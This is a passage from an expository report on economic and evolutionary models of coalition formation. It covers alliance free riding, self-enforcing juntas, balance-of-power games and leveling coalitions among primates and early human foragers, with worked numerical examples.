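So far this report has treated strength as fixed, but allies usually also decide how hard to fight, and they have two reasons to hold back. An ally's effort also helps its partner, so each would like the other to do more of the work. And winning the first fight is worth less than the whole prize, because the allies still have to divide it or fight over it. *Strategic aspects of fighting in alliances*, by the economist Kai Konrad, surveys both problems, calling the first free riding and the second hold-up. Together they imply that alliances should rarely benefit their members, yet people and states often form them, which economists call the alliance puzzle.

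*Olson vs. Coase* (Esteban and Sákovics 2002; journal version 2003) models alliances among three rivals. Each rival's chance of winning is proportional to its effort multiplied by its strength. The cost of effort is half its square, so each additional unit costs more than the last. The allies choose their efforts separately and fight each other if they win.

In the model, three equally strong rivals who fight separately each win a third of the time and have an expected payoff of 0.22 of the prize after subtracting the cost of effort. If two of them ally, each ally cuts its effort by more than half. Their combined effort is then lower than the outsider's, so they win only 46% of the time. Each ally's payoff falls to 0.15, while the outsider's rises to 0.41.

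The later fight causes more of this damage than the free riding does. If the two allies could agree on how hard each should fight but still fought over the prize, each would get only 0.16. If they chose their efforts separately but could divide the prize peacefully, each would get 0.219, almost as much as the 0.222 from fighting without an alliance. With both problems solved, each would get 0.23, slightly more than without an alliance. In this example, a credible agreement on sharing the prize raises the allies' payoffs several times as much as an agreement on effort.

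Esteban and Sákovics repeated the calculation for unequal rivals and found no combination of strengths at which two parties would both want to ally. An alliance always benefited the outsider. They also let the two allies care about each other's success, which raises their payoffs both in the alliance and when they fight separately. If each values the other's victory at half of its own, each gets 0.33 in the alliance and 0.39 outside it. The alliance fails unless the two agree completely about who should win.

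They conclude that Skaperdas's result no longer holds once the parties choose their effort. Their model does not fully test this, because it sets d to 1, where an alliance gains nothing even with fixed strengths. But raising d to 2 for three equal rivals supports their conclusion, since an ally then gets 0.056 of the prize and could get 0.111 by fighting separately. Pooling does help, but greater decisiveness also makes everyone spend more on fighting, including when the allies fight each other.

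How much this matters depends on whether people can choose their strength. A hunter's size and skill are fixed by the time he faces a bully, so the fixed-strength model may describe a short, dangerous fight well enough. In a long war or a political campaign, people have many chances to hold back. In economists' laboratory tests of the puzzle, subjects do not always hold back as much as the theory predicts.

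### How alliances might pay after all

One proposed solution is that allies can't easily replace each other's efforts. Free riding is less tempting when one ally has to hold the target down while the other strikes than when either could do the other's work. *Endogenous Alliances in Survival Contests* (Konishi and Pan, 2021) adds this to the kind of model that Esteban and Sákovics used. In this model, alliances form when efforts are moderately complementary, meaning that each makes the other more useful, but not when they are too easy or too hard to substitute.

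Limits on spending can also make an alliance worthwhile. Bloch describes a model by Konrad and Kovenock in which the highest bidder always wins and everyone loses what they bid. Suppose the strongest party can spend 0.3 of the prize's value in a fight and each of the other two can spend 0.2. The weaker two expect nothing if they fight separately, because the strongest can always outbid them. If they join, they can outbid it, and each expects 0.15 of the prize. The limits also reduce what they waste on the fight between themselves, since neither can spend more than 0.2 on it. The alliance works only if the strongest party is less than twice as strong as each of the others, which is also the threshold for two parties to win under the linear law.

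Allies may also face the same enemy on different fronts and help each other by sending resources. Bloch reports that such a gift sometimes leaves the giver better off, which can happen because the enemy has to move forces to the other front. *Alliance Mechanisms in General Lotto Games* (2026) extends this work to rivals who divide their budgets among several contests, and compares transferring money, transferring contests and doing both. Any of the three can raise the allies' total payoff in almost every case. Making both allies better off is harder. Transferring only money or only contests can do so only in limited sets of cases, while combining the two can do so in almost all cases.

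*Alliances and Technological Partnerships in Contests* (2026) distinguishes alliances, which raise the chance of winning but require members to share the prize, from technological partnerships, which make each member's effort less burdensome. Under extreme free riding, such partnerships can hold together an alliance of everyone only if members can block their technological partners from changing sides.

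### Animals that seek allies

Many animals form coalitions, although they cannot make formal agreements or trade contests. *Coalition formation* (Mesterton-Gibbons and Sherratt, 2007) models coalitions among animals whose strengths are fixed but differ. An animal seeks allies if its strength is below a threshold set by natural selection. The threshold is evolutionarily stable when no animal using a different one would leave more offspring. Seeking an ally lowers an animal's payoff by θ, and a coalition's effective strength is proportional to the combined strength of its members.

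An animal bears this cost whenever it searches, even if it finds no partner, so the cost is a stronger deterrent than the joining cost in the example above. If only half of all searches find a willing partner, a search cost of 1% of the prize deters an animal as much as a joining cost of 2%.

A coalition's effective strength may be more or less than the sum of its members' strengths. Mesterton-Gibbons and Sherratt call the opposite of synergy antergy, as when allies get in each other's way. They find that true coalitions are most likely when there is antergy, when strength reliably predicts who wins, and when strengths vary a lot, and they argue that primate alliances have all three features.

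Antergy is compatible with Skaperdas's condition because a contest in which strength reliably predicts the winner has a high d, which also provides increasing returns. In the ratio form, two equal allies with a d of 2 still gain if they lose up to 29% of their combined strength by fighting together. With a d of 3, they can lose up to 37%. This explains how coalitions can exist despite antergy, but not why antergy would favour them. One plausible reason is that strong animals can look for allies too. If fighting together were very effective, almost every animal would seek partners, and the weak would gain less from doing so.

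## When the winners turn on each other: stability of coalitions

In the models so far, allies who win a contest then fight each other for the prize. Real allies sometimes stay together after winning, so a party deciding whether to join a coalition has to judge whether it will last. In the opening example, whether three of the five victorious hunters would expel the other two depends on whether a group of three would last.

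### Caplow's triads

In 1956 the sociologist Theodore Caplow published a theory of coalitions among three parties, which prompted much of the later research on coalitions in sociology and psychology, including laboratory experiments. *On Coalition Formation in Simple Games* (Shenoy, 1978) restates the theory mathematically. Caplow assumed that allies' strengths add up and that each party wants to control as many of the others as possible. A party controls any ally weaker than itself and any outsider its coalition can beat.

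Caplow expected that if three parties had strengths of 2, 1.5 and 1.5, the two weaker ones would ally. They would be equals and together control the strongest. If one of them allied with the strongest instead, the pair would control the third party, but the strongest would control its ally. With strengths of 4, 1.5 and 1.5, he expected no coalition, because the two weaker parties cannot beat the strongest even together, and the strongest does not need either of them.

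Caplow's prediction is less definite when all three parties differ in strength, as with 2, 1.6 and 1.2. The strongest and the middle party each want the weakest as an ally, because each would then control both of the others. The weakest controls one other party whichever it joins, so Caplow predicted that it would join one of the two but could not say which.

In Caplow's theory, the weakest party ends up with an ally stronger than itself, but Caplow did not ask what that ally would do next.

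### Self-enforcing coalitions

In *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies* (2008), Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin modeled whether a winning coalition stays together when no outside authority enforces promises, as in juntas and ruling parties. Any subgroup with more than half of the total strength can expel everyone else, by vote or by force. Those expelled get nothing and never return. The survivors can then expel each other by the same rule, and when the expulsions stop, those left divide the prize in proportion to their strength. In the model, everyone knows everyone's strength, the stronger side always wins, and the winners lose nothing by fighting.

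A coalition is self-enforcing if no subgroup is both able to expel the rest and stable after doing so. The definition refers to itself, so the way to apply it is to start with the smallest groups and work upwards:

1. A single party is self-enforcing, since nobody is left to expel it.
2. A pair is self-enforcing only if its members are exactly equal. Otherwise the stronger one has more than half of the pair's strength and expels the other.
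3. For a group of three, look at every subgroup with more than half of the group's strength. If any of these is self-enforcing, the group of three is not.
4. Continue in the same way up to the whole group. If the whole group is self-enforcing, nothing happens. If not, the self-enforcing majority with the least total strength takes over.

The last rule follows from how the winners share the prize. Any two majorities have at least one member in common, and that member gets a larger share in the coalition with less total strength. The change happens in one round, because anyone who expected to lose out in a second would refuse to help with the first.

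If three parties have strengths of 2, 1.5 and 1.5, a majority needs more than 2.5 of the total of 5. The two weaker parties have 3 between them, so they can remove the strongest. Neither can then remove the other, because neither has more than half of the remaining strength. When the prize is divided in proportion to strength, each one's share rises from 30% to 50%.

If three parties have strengths of 2, 1.6 and 1.2, a majority needs more than 2.4. The two weaker parties have 2.8 together, so they could remove the strongest. But the middle party would then have more than half of the remaining strength and would expel the weakest, so the weakest refuses and keeps its quarter of the prize. Neither of the weaker parties will join the strongest against the other, because the strongest would then expel its partner, so all three stay.

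With strengths of 4, 1.5 and 1.5, the strongest member has more than half of the total, so it expels the other two and rules alone, even though those two are equally strong.

When all three stay, their distrust protects the weak as well as the strong, because the strongest cannot find an ally to help it expel anyone. But the model fixes the shares in proportion to strength. If the strongest party in the second case took the whole prize, the weakest would get nothing whether it accepted this or helped the middle party overthrow the strongest.

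### How equal the weak have to be

These results depend on more than the weaker parties' total strength. Two parties of strength 1.4 can remove a rival of strength 2 because each is assured that the other cannot expel it. Parties of strength 1.6 and 1.2 have the same combined strength but lack that assurance, so they cannot remove the rival.

The equality has to be exact. If one ally has a strength of 1.41 and the other 1.39, the stronger will expel the weaker, so the weaker refuses to join. Egorov and Sonin (2026), in *The Political Economics of Non-democracy*, deal with ties by asking which groups would remain stable after tiny random changes in everyone's strength. No pair would remain stable. Groups of nearly equal members are stable only if their size is one less than a power of two (1, 3, 7, 15 and so on).

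Three near-equals are stable because any two who expelled the third would be an unstable pair. A stable three can take over a group of four or five. It can also take over a group of six, because when six people split into two threes, one side is bound to be slightly stronger. Seven is the next size at which no stable subgroup has a majority.

By this reasoning, three of the five victorious hunters would expel the other two. Those two would expect this and refuse to fight, so the coalition of five would never form. If the hunters differ slightly in strength, the model predicts an even stranger outcome for the opening example, in which the man of strength 3 and four of the hunters expel the fifth.

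More allies can make the weak worse off. Three near-equals of strength 1 can remove a man of strength 2.5, but four cannot. The four would not last as a group, and any three of them would face a combined strength of 3.5, because the model counts everyone outside a coalition as its opponent. I would not expect real hunters to behave like this, because the prediction depends on people calculating several expulsions ahead and on bystanders never staying neutral. The general point, that a large coalition may contain a smaller one that would be better off without the rest, does not require people to calculate so far ahead.

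The member who refuses need not be the weakest. Polborn and Polborn describe a junta whose members have strengths of 20, 11, 7 and 3. The three weaker members could remove the strongest by 21 to 20, but the member with 11 would then outweigh the other two, so those two refuse. Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin assign strengths of 20, 10, 5, 4 and 3 to Stalin and four of his subordinates. The four together have 22, enough to remove Stalin, but the three weakest would then have 12 against Beria's 10 and would expel him. So Beria does not act against Stalin while he is alive, and when Stalin dies the other three remove Beria. The numbers are invented to fit the story, but the example shows how a dominant individual can be safe because his strongest rival needs him.

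The evidence from actual regimes is mixed. Egorov and Sonin report that African ruling coalitions tend to be large and to represent ethnic groups roughly in proportion to their share of the population. This fits a model in which the ruling group is often bigger than the smallest possible majority, although a wish to avoid civil war could produce the same pattern. Insiders often overthrow rulers. The political scientist Milan Svolik studied 303 authoritarian rulers who lost power by nonconstitutional means between 1945 and 2002, and estimated that coups deposed 205 of them.

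### One half of all resources

In the model of Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin, winning does not make anyone stronger, but a state that wins a war may take over the loser's land and army. *Stability in Anarchic International Systems*, by Niou and Ordeshook, models states that both want resources and fight with them, and that have no outside power to enforce their agreements. It builds on a balance-of-power game they published in 1986, in which any coalition with more than half of all resources can take what it likes from the rest.

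In this game a state is safe from elimination only if some coalition needs it to reach a majority. Suppose four states have 40, 30, 25 and 5% of the resources. Any two of the three larger states have a majority without the smallest, so no coalition needs it and the others can divide its resources. If the shares were 45, 30, 20 and 5%, the smallest would be safe, because the second and third states together have exactly 50% and could not defeat the largest without it.

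A state that another state needs may still have to give up resources to stay safe. In the earlier example, let the strengths of 2, 1.6 and 1.2 be resources, and let the two stronger states threaten the weakest. The weakest can give 0.4 to the strongest, bringing it to 2.4, exactly half of the total. The strongest can do no better than accept, because it would need an ally to get more than half, and no ally would help it gain a majority that it could then use against that ally. The other two cannot attack the strongest, since together they have only the other half. All three states survive, but the weakest has given up a third of its resources.

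According to Polborn and Polborn, a distribution of resources in this model is stable only if one party has exactly half. Ordeshook, Niou and Rose distinguish this from a weaker kind of stability, in which no state risks losing its sovereignty. In the stronger kind, resources shift only because some economies do better than others. The three states in the example have only the weaker kind before the payment and both kinds after it. But if the state with half of the resources then grows even slightly faster than the others, it can conquer them. Ordeshook and colleagues extend the theory to growth and preventive war.

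The critical share of total strength that an individual needs to match a coalition is one half only if strengths add up, as in the linear law. Against ten opponents with one unit of strength each, he then needs 10 of the 20 units. Under the square law he would need 100 of 110 units, or 91%. In the combat model where individual ability also protects the fighter and the exponent on numbers is 1/2, he would need only about 24%. A rule that nobody may hold more than half of all resources would therefore be stricter than necessary under the square law and far too lax where numbers count for little.

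In *Pillage and property*, Jordan (2006) studies an even harsher world, in which any coalition can rob any weaker one without cost or risk. Anyone who would neither gain nor lose from a robbery stays out of it. If wealth is the only source of power, a division of wealth is safe from every robbery only if each owner is at least as rich as all the others combined. So either one party owns everything or two parties own half each.

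Other divisions can last if people think ahead. Suppose one party owns half of the wealth and two others own a quarter each. The richest could rob one of them if the other stood aside, but the bystander would be next, so it helps the victim, and together they match the richest. The two weaker parties unite out of the same fear of being next that kept the weakest party from rebelling in the model of Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin.

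In *Asymmetric majority pillage games*, Kerber, Rowat and Yoshihara (2023) model people who have some strength of their own in addition to the strength their wealth gives them. If owning everything adds 1 unit to a person's strength, an individual who owns everything can keep it if his own strength is at least the others' combined strength minus 1. Against five hunters of strength 1 each, he would need a strength of 4 rather than 5. A coalition that waits while one individual collects useful resources may therefore no longer be strong enough to check him.

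Kerber and colleagues also examine trios in which no division is safe from every robbery. The only arrangement that can last in these trios is for two parties to split everything equally and the third to get nothing. The split stays equal even when the parties differ in individual strength, but if they differ too much, no stable arrangement exists.

### When the stronger side can lose

Polborn and Polborn designed their three-party model partly to test what happens when the outcome of a fight is uncertain. Uncertainty helps the weak because allies no longer have to be exactly equal in strength. Suppose the strengths are 2, 1.5 and 1.4. If the stronger side always wins, the weakest party refuses an alliance because its ally would be sure to expel it afterwards. If the outcome is uncertain, the weakest party has a reasonable prospect of beating its ally, and it gains by joining unless the decisiveness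 d is above about 13. If the two weaker parties have strengths of 1.6 and 1.2, they are still too unequal, and the weakest prefers peace to an alliance against the strongest at every d above 1.

But that peace does not last either. When d is 2, the strongest party can attack the weakest one-on-one, because the middle party does better by staying out. The attack raises the strongest party's expected share of the prize from 42% to 45% and the middle party's from 33% to 46%, while the weakest party's falls from 25% to 10%. Polborn and Polborn see something similar in Rome, where Octavian removed Lepidus in 36 BC while Mark Antony stayed out. Octavian then defeated Antony.

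When d is 4, the middle party attacks the strongest instead, and the weakest joins because it can expect 19% of the prize by joining and 15% by waiting. Polborn and Polborn find that few trios are stable at any d, and almost none when d is above 20. This is surprising because a very high d makes outcomes nearly certain, as they are in Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin's model, where most trios without a dominant member are stable. The results differ because Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin require a majority to agree before anyone is expelled, while Polborn and Polborn let one party start a fight and force the others to choose. So a group's stability may depend as much on who can start a fight as on who would win it.

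### When nobody is sure who is strongest

Uncertainty about strength can have much the same effect as uncertainty about the fight. Suppose the weakest of the three parties has a quarter of the prize in peace and is sure that an alliance would remove the strongest. It should join if it thinks it has more than a 25% chance of beating its ally afterwards. If the two allies can't tell which of them is stronger, each would put that chance at about 50%, so they may form an alliance that full information would have prevented.

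Misjudging an ally's strength can also lead people into alliances they regret. After Lenin died in 1924, Stalin allied with Zinoviev and Kamenev against Trotsky. He then turned on Zinoviev and Kamenev with the help of Bukharin, Rykov and Tomsky, whom he expelled from the politburo in 1929 and 1930. If everyone had known Stalin's strength and looked ahead, Zinoviev and Kamenev should have refused to help him. Polborn and Polborn remark that few observers in 1924 would have picked Stalin as the most powerful man in the politburo, which would explain why so many of his colleagues thought it safe to join him.

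### Promises and the cost of fighting

If an outside authority could enforce promises, the middle party could guarantee the weakest its share, and the two of them could remove the strongest. But the strongest could make the weakest the same kind of offer. Suppose the two weaker parties are about to agree to split the prize evenly. The strongest, who would otherwise get nothing, can offer the weakest 60%, and the middle party can then offer more. Whichever two parties sign first will win at the expense of the third, so enforceable promises make it easier to remove any of the three, not just the strongest.

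Without enforcement, a party can sometimes make itself trustworthy by giving up some of its strength. Polborn and Polborn mention an extension by Fan (2019) in which people can destroy their own power to do this. If the middle party in the example of 2, 1.6 and 1.2 cut its strength to 1.2, the pair would still outweigh the strongest by 2.4 to 2, and neither ally could expel the other. The middle party would get half the prize instead of a third.

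Destructive fights can also keep the winners from turning on each other. Suppose the strengths are 2, 1.6 and 0.6. If fights destroy nothing, the weakest party refuses to join the middle one, because the middle one would expel it afterwards. Now suppose every fight destroys 35% of whatever the parties are fighting over. After a joint victory the weakest would own 27% of what was left, so attacking it would destroy more than the middle party could take from it. The weakest can therefore join safely, and its share rises from 14% to 18% of the original prize, even after the damage from the first fight. Polborn and Polborn argue more generally that losses from war tend to keep two survivors at peace, and that this can make the first war more likely.

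## Evolutionary models of coalitions that level a hierarchy

Most of the models so far assume that each party works out in advance what it would gain from a coalition, which baboons can't do and people often don't. Evolutionary biologists instead ask which habits of fighting, helping and giving way would spread in a group that already has a hierarchy, and whether those habits would flatten it. Their models differ on how steep a hierarchy a coalition can level, mainly because they rest on different assumptions about what determines a coalition's strength.

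### How large the top male's share can be

Pandit and van Schaik (2003), in *A model for leveling coalitions among primate males*, consider a group of N males who compete for a fixed number of fertilizations. Each male's share is smaller than that of the male ranked just above him by a constant fraction, b, called the contest potential. If b is 0.3, the second male gets 70% as much as the top male, the third gets 70% as much as the second, and so on. When b is close to 0, all males get about the same share, and when b is 1, the top male gets everything. A male can guard one fertile female but not several at once, so b depends largely on how many females are fertile at the same time. It is low in large groups and in species whose females are all fertile in the same season.

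In this model, a coalition's strength is the sum of its members' shares. If it is stronger than the top male, it can make the shares more equal, which amounts to lowering b and leaves everyone's rank unchanged.

No leveling coalition can succeed if b is 1/2 or more. To see why, set the top male's share to 1 and add up the shares of everyone below him:

(1 − b) + (1 − b)² + … + (1 − b)^(N−1) = [(1 − b) − (1 − b)^N] / b

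This sum exceeds 1 only if (1 − b) − (1 − b)^N is greater than b. Since (1 − b)^N is positive, 1 − b must be greater than b, so b must be below 1/2. When b is 1/2, the others have shares of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, which never add up to 1, however many males there are.

Each member must also get a larger share when b falls. Making the shares slightly more equal takes from the highest-ranking males and gives to the rest, and the dividing line between them depends on b. In a group of ten, the two requirements work out as follows:

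| Contest potential | Top male's share | How many of the lowest-ranking males it takes to outweigh him | How many of the lowest-ranking males gain if b falls slightly |
|---|---|---|---|
| b = 0.1 | 15% | 3 | 6 |
| b = 0.2 | 22% | 5 | 7 |
| b = 0.3 | 31% | 7 | 7 |
| b = 0.4 | 40% | 9 | 8 |
| b = 0.5 | 50% | no number is enough | 9 |

When b is 0.3, the seven lowest-ranking males together have 1.05 times the top male's share, while the six lowest have only 0.71 times his share. Only the seven lowest gain from leveling, so a coalition is barely possible. When b is 0.4, a coalition would need the second-ranking male, who loses if the shares become more equal. With ten males, a coalition can have a large enough combined share and include only males who gain when b is below about 0.38, or in a narrow range just under 1/2.

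The members would also disagree about how far to go. When b starts at 0.3, the fourth-ranking male does best if b falls to about 0.18, which raises his share from 10.6% to 11.5%. Under complete equality he would get 10%, less than he started with. The lowest-ranking male would gain the most from complete equality.

These figures leave out the costs of acting together. Pandit and van Schaik suppose that coordination gets harder with the number of pairs in a coalition, and in one version each pair costs every member 0.4% of the group's fertilizations. A coalition of two then costs each member 0.4%, but a coalition of seven contains 21 pairs and costs each member 8.4%, far more than the fourth-ranking male could gain. Without this cost, coalitions in a group of 11 would most often have six members, whereas those of real baboons average between two and three. With it, they shrink to a realistic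 size but consist mostly of the lowest-ranking males, and many real ones come from the middle ranks. (*How males form coalitions against group rivals*, from 2014, describes a later test on Assamese macaques.)

Pandit and van Schaik think that human foragers fit the version without costs. Foragers' leveling coalitions are large, and language may make coordination easy. Most men also have only one wife, which suggests a low b. If foragers do fit this version, the hunting weapons and moral communities that Boehm emphasized may not be needed to explain their equality.

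That suggestion depends on the model's most questionable assumption, that a male's share can stand in for his strength. Pandit and van Schaik argue that males fight harder when more is at stake, and they assume that this matters more than differences in fighting ability. The contest potential is therefore not a strength ratio. Suppose that each male is only 10% weaker than the one above him, but that the females are fertile at different times, so the top male gets 60% of the fertilizations. The second and third males together have 1.7 times his fighting ability, yet in this model all nine other males together would fail against him. Van Schaik and colleagues later found a few cases in which two males had displaced the top one even though b was above 1/2. They concluded that males' combined fighting ability may be enough to win even when their combined share is too small.

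The model also assumes that nobody comes to the top male's aid. Ihara (2024), in *Models of animal coalitions and their implications for human evolution*, objects that the model rules out any gain from attacks by high-ranking males on lower-ranking ones. Such attacks outnumber revolts in 14 of the 19 sets of observations that Ihara lists. The omission matters for leveling because, when b is 0.3, the top two males together have 1.7 times the top male's share, easily enough to defeat the seven lowest. The second-ranking male would have a reason to help, since leveling reduces his share too.

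The 2004 version of the model, by van Schaik and colleagues, adds coalitions that take over higher ranks. A male who moves up one rank gains b times the higher rank's share of fertilizations. In a group of ten, the third-ranking male gains 6.5% of the fertilizations by moving up to second place when b is 0.3, but only 1.4% when b is 0.1. If each member loses the equivalent of 2% of the fertilizations by joining, a takeover by the second and third males is profitable only when b is 0.3, although they are strong enough at either value. Where b is low, van Schaik and colleagues therefore expect subordinates to level the shares without changing the ranks. Where b is high, they expect neither kind of revolt, only coalitions in which a high-ranking male helps a relative rise past a male who ranks between them.

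### Alliances that grow out of shared victories

In *Dynamics of Alliance Formation and the Egalitarian Revolution*, Gavrilets, Duenez-Guzman and Vose (2008) simulated individuals who each have a positive or negative affinity toward every other and tend to help those they like. They left out any comparison of gains and losses because they argued that apes and early humans could not have solved the equations in most coalition models.

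All affinities start at zero. When two individuals fight, every other group member has a 50% chance of noticing in the standard version. Anyone who notices may join either side. The chance of helping someone is 5% when the affinity is zero, rising toward 100% for friends and falling toward zero for enemies. After the fight, affinities rise among the winners, rise half as much among the losers, and fall between the two sides. All affinities fade with time.

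A side's strength is its members' average fighting ability times the square of their number, as in Lanchester's square law. Its chance of winning is its share of the two sides' total strength. An individual with an ability of 9 therefore has a 25% chance of beating three opponents with an ability of 3 each. If a side's strength were the sum of its members' abilities, the chance would be 50%.

Under these rules, alliances appear abruptly. As Gavrilets and colleagues raised the group's size, the chance of noticing a fight, or the readiness to join in, or made affinities fade more slowly, a small further change eventually took the group from no alliances to at least one whose members always supported each other. A group with no alliances may therefore be very close to forming one. This happens because individuals who win together like each other more, help each other more often, and so win together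 more often, while forgetting pulls their affinities back toward zero. Group size matters because a fight in a larger group has more witnesses. Among strangers, a fight attracts 0.4 helpers on average in a group of ten and 1.4 in a group of 30.

Members of an alliance do about equally well whatever their fighting abilities, but individuals outside it, or in a smaller alliance, can do much worse. In the model by Gavrilets and colleagues, the whole group became equal only when individuals could die and be replaced by newcomers who inherited most of a parent's or role model's friendships. Members of the largest alliance then win more fights and leave more successors, who join the same alliance, so within several generations it can include everyone.

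Under some conditions, the alliance falls apart soon after the last outsider joins. Shared victories over outsiders had held it together, an effect that is strongest in small groups, and now its members have only each other to fight. Smaller alliances then form, one of them gradually absorbs the rest, and the cycle repeats. Gavrilets and colleagues conjecture that a group-wide alliance lasts if the average affinity is more than about three times its standard deviation, because a run of quarrels is then unlikely to turn any two members into enemies. Alliances in this model break up through quarrels, rather than through the calculated expulsions in the models of juntas and ruling parties.

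Gavrilets and colleagues also speculate about why equality gave way to hierarchy when the first civilizations arose. Weapons, information and stores of food may have come to decide conflicts more than numbers did. In the model, this would make individuals' fighting abilities far more unequal and invalidate the square law, which would make equality unstable. If better weapons triple the ability of the individual who had a 25% chance against three opponents, the chance rises to 50% under the square law. If the opponents' strengths also simply add up instead of following the square law, it rises to 75%.

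The model assumes rather than derives the square law. It also assumes that individuals join fights without regard to their chances of winning, so it has no joining threshold. Better memory and awareness would push a group towards equality, but the model does not show that humans became equal because they became cleverer. Gavrilets and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows whether apes and humans fall on opposite sides of the transition. The comparative study *Socioecology, but not cognition, predicts male coalitions across primates* is evidence against intelligence as the cause, at least in other primates.

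### Why a bystander would help the victim

Gavrilets later modelled why anyone would take a risk to protect an unrelated victim who will never return the favour. In *On the evolutionary origins of the egalitarian syndrome* (2012), he proposed that bystanders do so because they suffer when a rival gets richer.

The popular magazine article "Are we hardwired to cooperate or bully?" (*Science Illustrated*) gives his simplest example. Three individuals have one unit of food each, and each produces a third of the group's offspring. One then takes another's unit, leaving the three with 2, 0 and 1. If offspring were proportional to food, the bystander would still produce a third. But if offspring are proportional to the square of each individual's food, the ratio becomes 4:0:1, and the bystander's share drops from 33% to 20% even though nobody took its food.

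The rule that turns food into offspring is the ratio form of the contest success function, with food in place of strength, and the exponent d says how steeply success rises with wealth. Whenever d is above 1, a bystander loses if food passes from a poorer individual to a richer one. The next table shows how much of its reproductive success a bystander loses in the same kind of theft, when everyone in the group starts with one unit:

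| Exponent | Group of 3 | Group of 5 | Group of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| d = 1 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| d = 2 | 40% | 29% | 17% |
| d = 3 | 67% | 55% | 38% |
| d = 4 | 82% | 74% | 58% |

The bystander therefore has the most to protect in a small group where reproduction is very unequal. In effect, each individual does best when it has as much as possible and the others all have equal amounts.

To test whether this motive outweighs the harm from fighting, Gavrilets simulated 200 groups, with ten members each in most runs. Each individual finds 50 units of food in its life, and each time another group member may try to take the food. The owner and the bully each decide whether to fight or back down. A third individual watches and can fight on the owner's side, but it gets none of the food and can only lose from the fight itself. Three genes set how strong an individual must be relative to its opponent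 before it will fight as an owner, a bully or a helper. These genes mutate, and they spread according to how many offspring their carriers have.

Without helpers, the harm from losing a fight makes individuals cautious. Weaker owners hand over their food without a fight, bullies have little respect for ownership, and the group stays very unequal. Gavrilets then added helpers and ran the model with all 729 combinations of six parameters, each set to one of three values. The parameters included the exponent d, set to 2, 3 or 4, and the harm from losing a fight, set to 2, 4 or 8 times the value of the food.

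The most important factor was the strength of a pair. Gavrilets multiplied the two partners' average strength by 2^e, where e is the numbers exponent. A pair counts as two individuals when e is 1, and as four when e is 2, as in the square law. Helping evolved mainly when e was 3 or more, so that a pair counted as at least eight. Small groups, a high d and accurate judgement of others' strength also favoured helping. Where helping evolved, it greatly reduced bullying but did not end it, and owners became more willing to defend their food.

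Requiring an exponent of 3 is demanding, because the square law's exponent is only 2 and Lanchester's critics already think that law overrates numbers in hand-to-hand fights. The required exponent may be so high partly because Gavrilets allowed only one helper. Under the square law, an owner with two helpers would count as nine, slightly more than the eight for an owner with one helper when e is 3. Gavrilets expects that several helpers would strengthen the effect.

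But having several potential helpers would also let each one free ride on the others, like the fifth hunter, because everyone except the bully benefits when a theft fails. Gavrilets avoided this problem by having exactly one bystander watch each theft.

A steep hierarchy encourages helping in Gavrilets's model but prevents leveling coalitions in Pandit and van Schaik's. The results differ because the models link wealth and strength differently. In Gavrilets's model, each individual's strength is fixed and a higher d only changes how many offspring the rich have, so steepness gives bystanders more reason to intervene without making the bully harder to beat. In Pandit and van Schaik's model, the same shares measure both the prize and the top male's strength, so a higher b makes him harder to beat.

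Both effects could occur in the same group, as they do in the 2004 model. Whether a steep hierarchy makes a leveling coalition more or less likely therefore depends on whether the advantages of the top position also make its holder stronger. A male baboon who fathers many offspring does not grow larger as a result, though he may fight harder to keep his position. A ruler who collects taxes can hire soldiers, so inequality weakens the coalition while giving people more reason to join it.

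### Gossip and a sudden shift to equality

Calmettes and Weiss (2017), in *The emergence of egalitarianism in a model of early human societies*, proposed that language enabled early humans to level hierarchies. By gossiping, people who resent a dominant individual can find each other and agree to act together, which apes can hardly do by grooming.

The model covers the 15 males in a band of 30. Each man has a dominance score that combines his drive and ability to dominate with his resentment of being dominated. The score rises from zero at birth to a peak at 25 and falls back to zero at 50, when he dies. A coalition's score is the sum of its members' scores multiplied by a gossip factor, which is well below 1 when language is poor. Each man joins a coalition if his joining raises its score and gives him a higher score than he has alone.

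The threshold for a coalition of the whole group follows directly. If G is the maximum value of the gossip factor and N is the size of the group, the coalition outscores the top man when:

G > (top man's score / sum of everyone's scores) × [1 + (N/150)²]

The last factor reflects how hard it is to keep up with many people, and 150 is a rough estimate of the largest group that gossip can hold together. For a band of 15, this factor is only 1.01, so G just has to exceed the top man's share of the total score. In a typical run, the whole group dominated intermittently once G reached 0.15 and permanently when G was above 0.35. Between those values, equality lapsed whenever an unusually forceful man reached his prime.

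The condition can also be written as a strength ratio. If one man has a score of R and the other 14 have scores of 1, a G of 0.15 is enough when R is below about 2.4, and a G of 0.35 when R is below about 7.4. Both limits are lower than the linear law's limit of 14 because a coalition with poor communication is much weaker than the sum of its members.

These limits are hard to interpret because the sum also includes the top man's own score. They mark the point at which he does better by joining everyone else than by standing alone. The other 14 alone can outscore him only when R is below about 2.1 in the first case and 4.9 in the second.

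In this model, the shift is sudden because a large coalition loses hardly any more to poor communication than a small one does. If joining forces is beneficial at all, so is adding another member, and control passes directly from one man to all 15 without an intermediate coalition of five or eight. When Calmettes and Weiss made gossip harder to maintain in larger groups, smaller coalitions shared power, with about ten coalitions of roughly 150 people each in a population of 1,500. In the affinity model, by contrast, the shift was sudden because friendships were self-reinforcing.

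Calmettes and Weiss report that free riders make little difference. They multiplied each possible coalition's score by a random number between 0 and 1 to represent shirking by its members, and the shift still occurred, at a G of 0.18 instead of 0.15. But the group-wide coalition that finally formed always had a number above 0.95, meaning its members barely shirked. The simulation kept trying coalitions until it found one whose members nearly all cooperated. Individuals in the simulation could not choose between fighting and staying at home, so it does not show that people would choose to fight.

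The model also barely covers what happens inside the coalition. Calmettes and Weiss argue that its members must be equal because anyone who tried to dominate the others would provoke the same resentment. But nobody in the model divides a prize, so no faction can gain by taking the others' shares, and the expulsions that destroyed the winning coalitions in the previous section cannot happen. Calmettes and Weiss describe their model as a possible scenario for the change, not as a model of how it evolved.

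They also conclude that equality had to come before weapons. They simulated a hierarchical group of 30 chimpanzees and multiplied the death rate from violence within the group by 200, to represent chimpanzees fighting at their usual rate but with weapons. The group died out within 90 years. This result assumes that the animals keep fighting as often even though each fight has become far more dangerous. In Gavrilets's model of bullies and owners, individuals evolve to avoid fights when fighting is harmful, and a hierarchy can then persist with little violence. Boehm's cases of ambush also suggest that weapons could have helped bring about equality.

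### Choosing a weak ally

Ihara models when a revolt is more attractive than siding with the strong. Two of three individuals fight, and the third can support either or stay out. A pair's strength is the sum of its members' strengths multiplied by a synergy coefficient, s. When s is 2, two equal partners are four times as strong as one alone, the same as under the square law.

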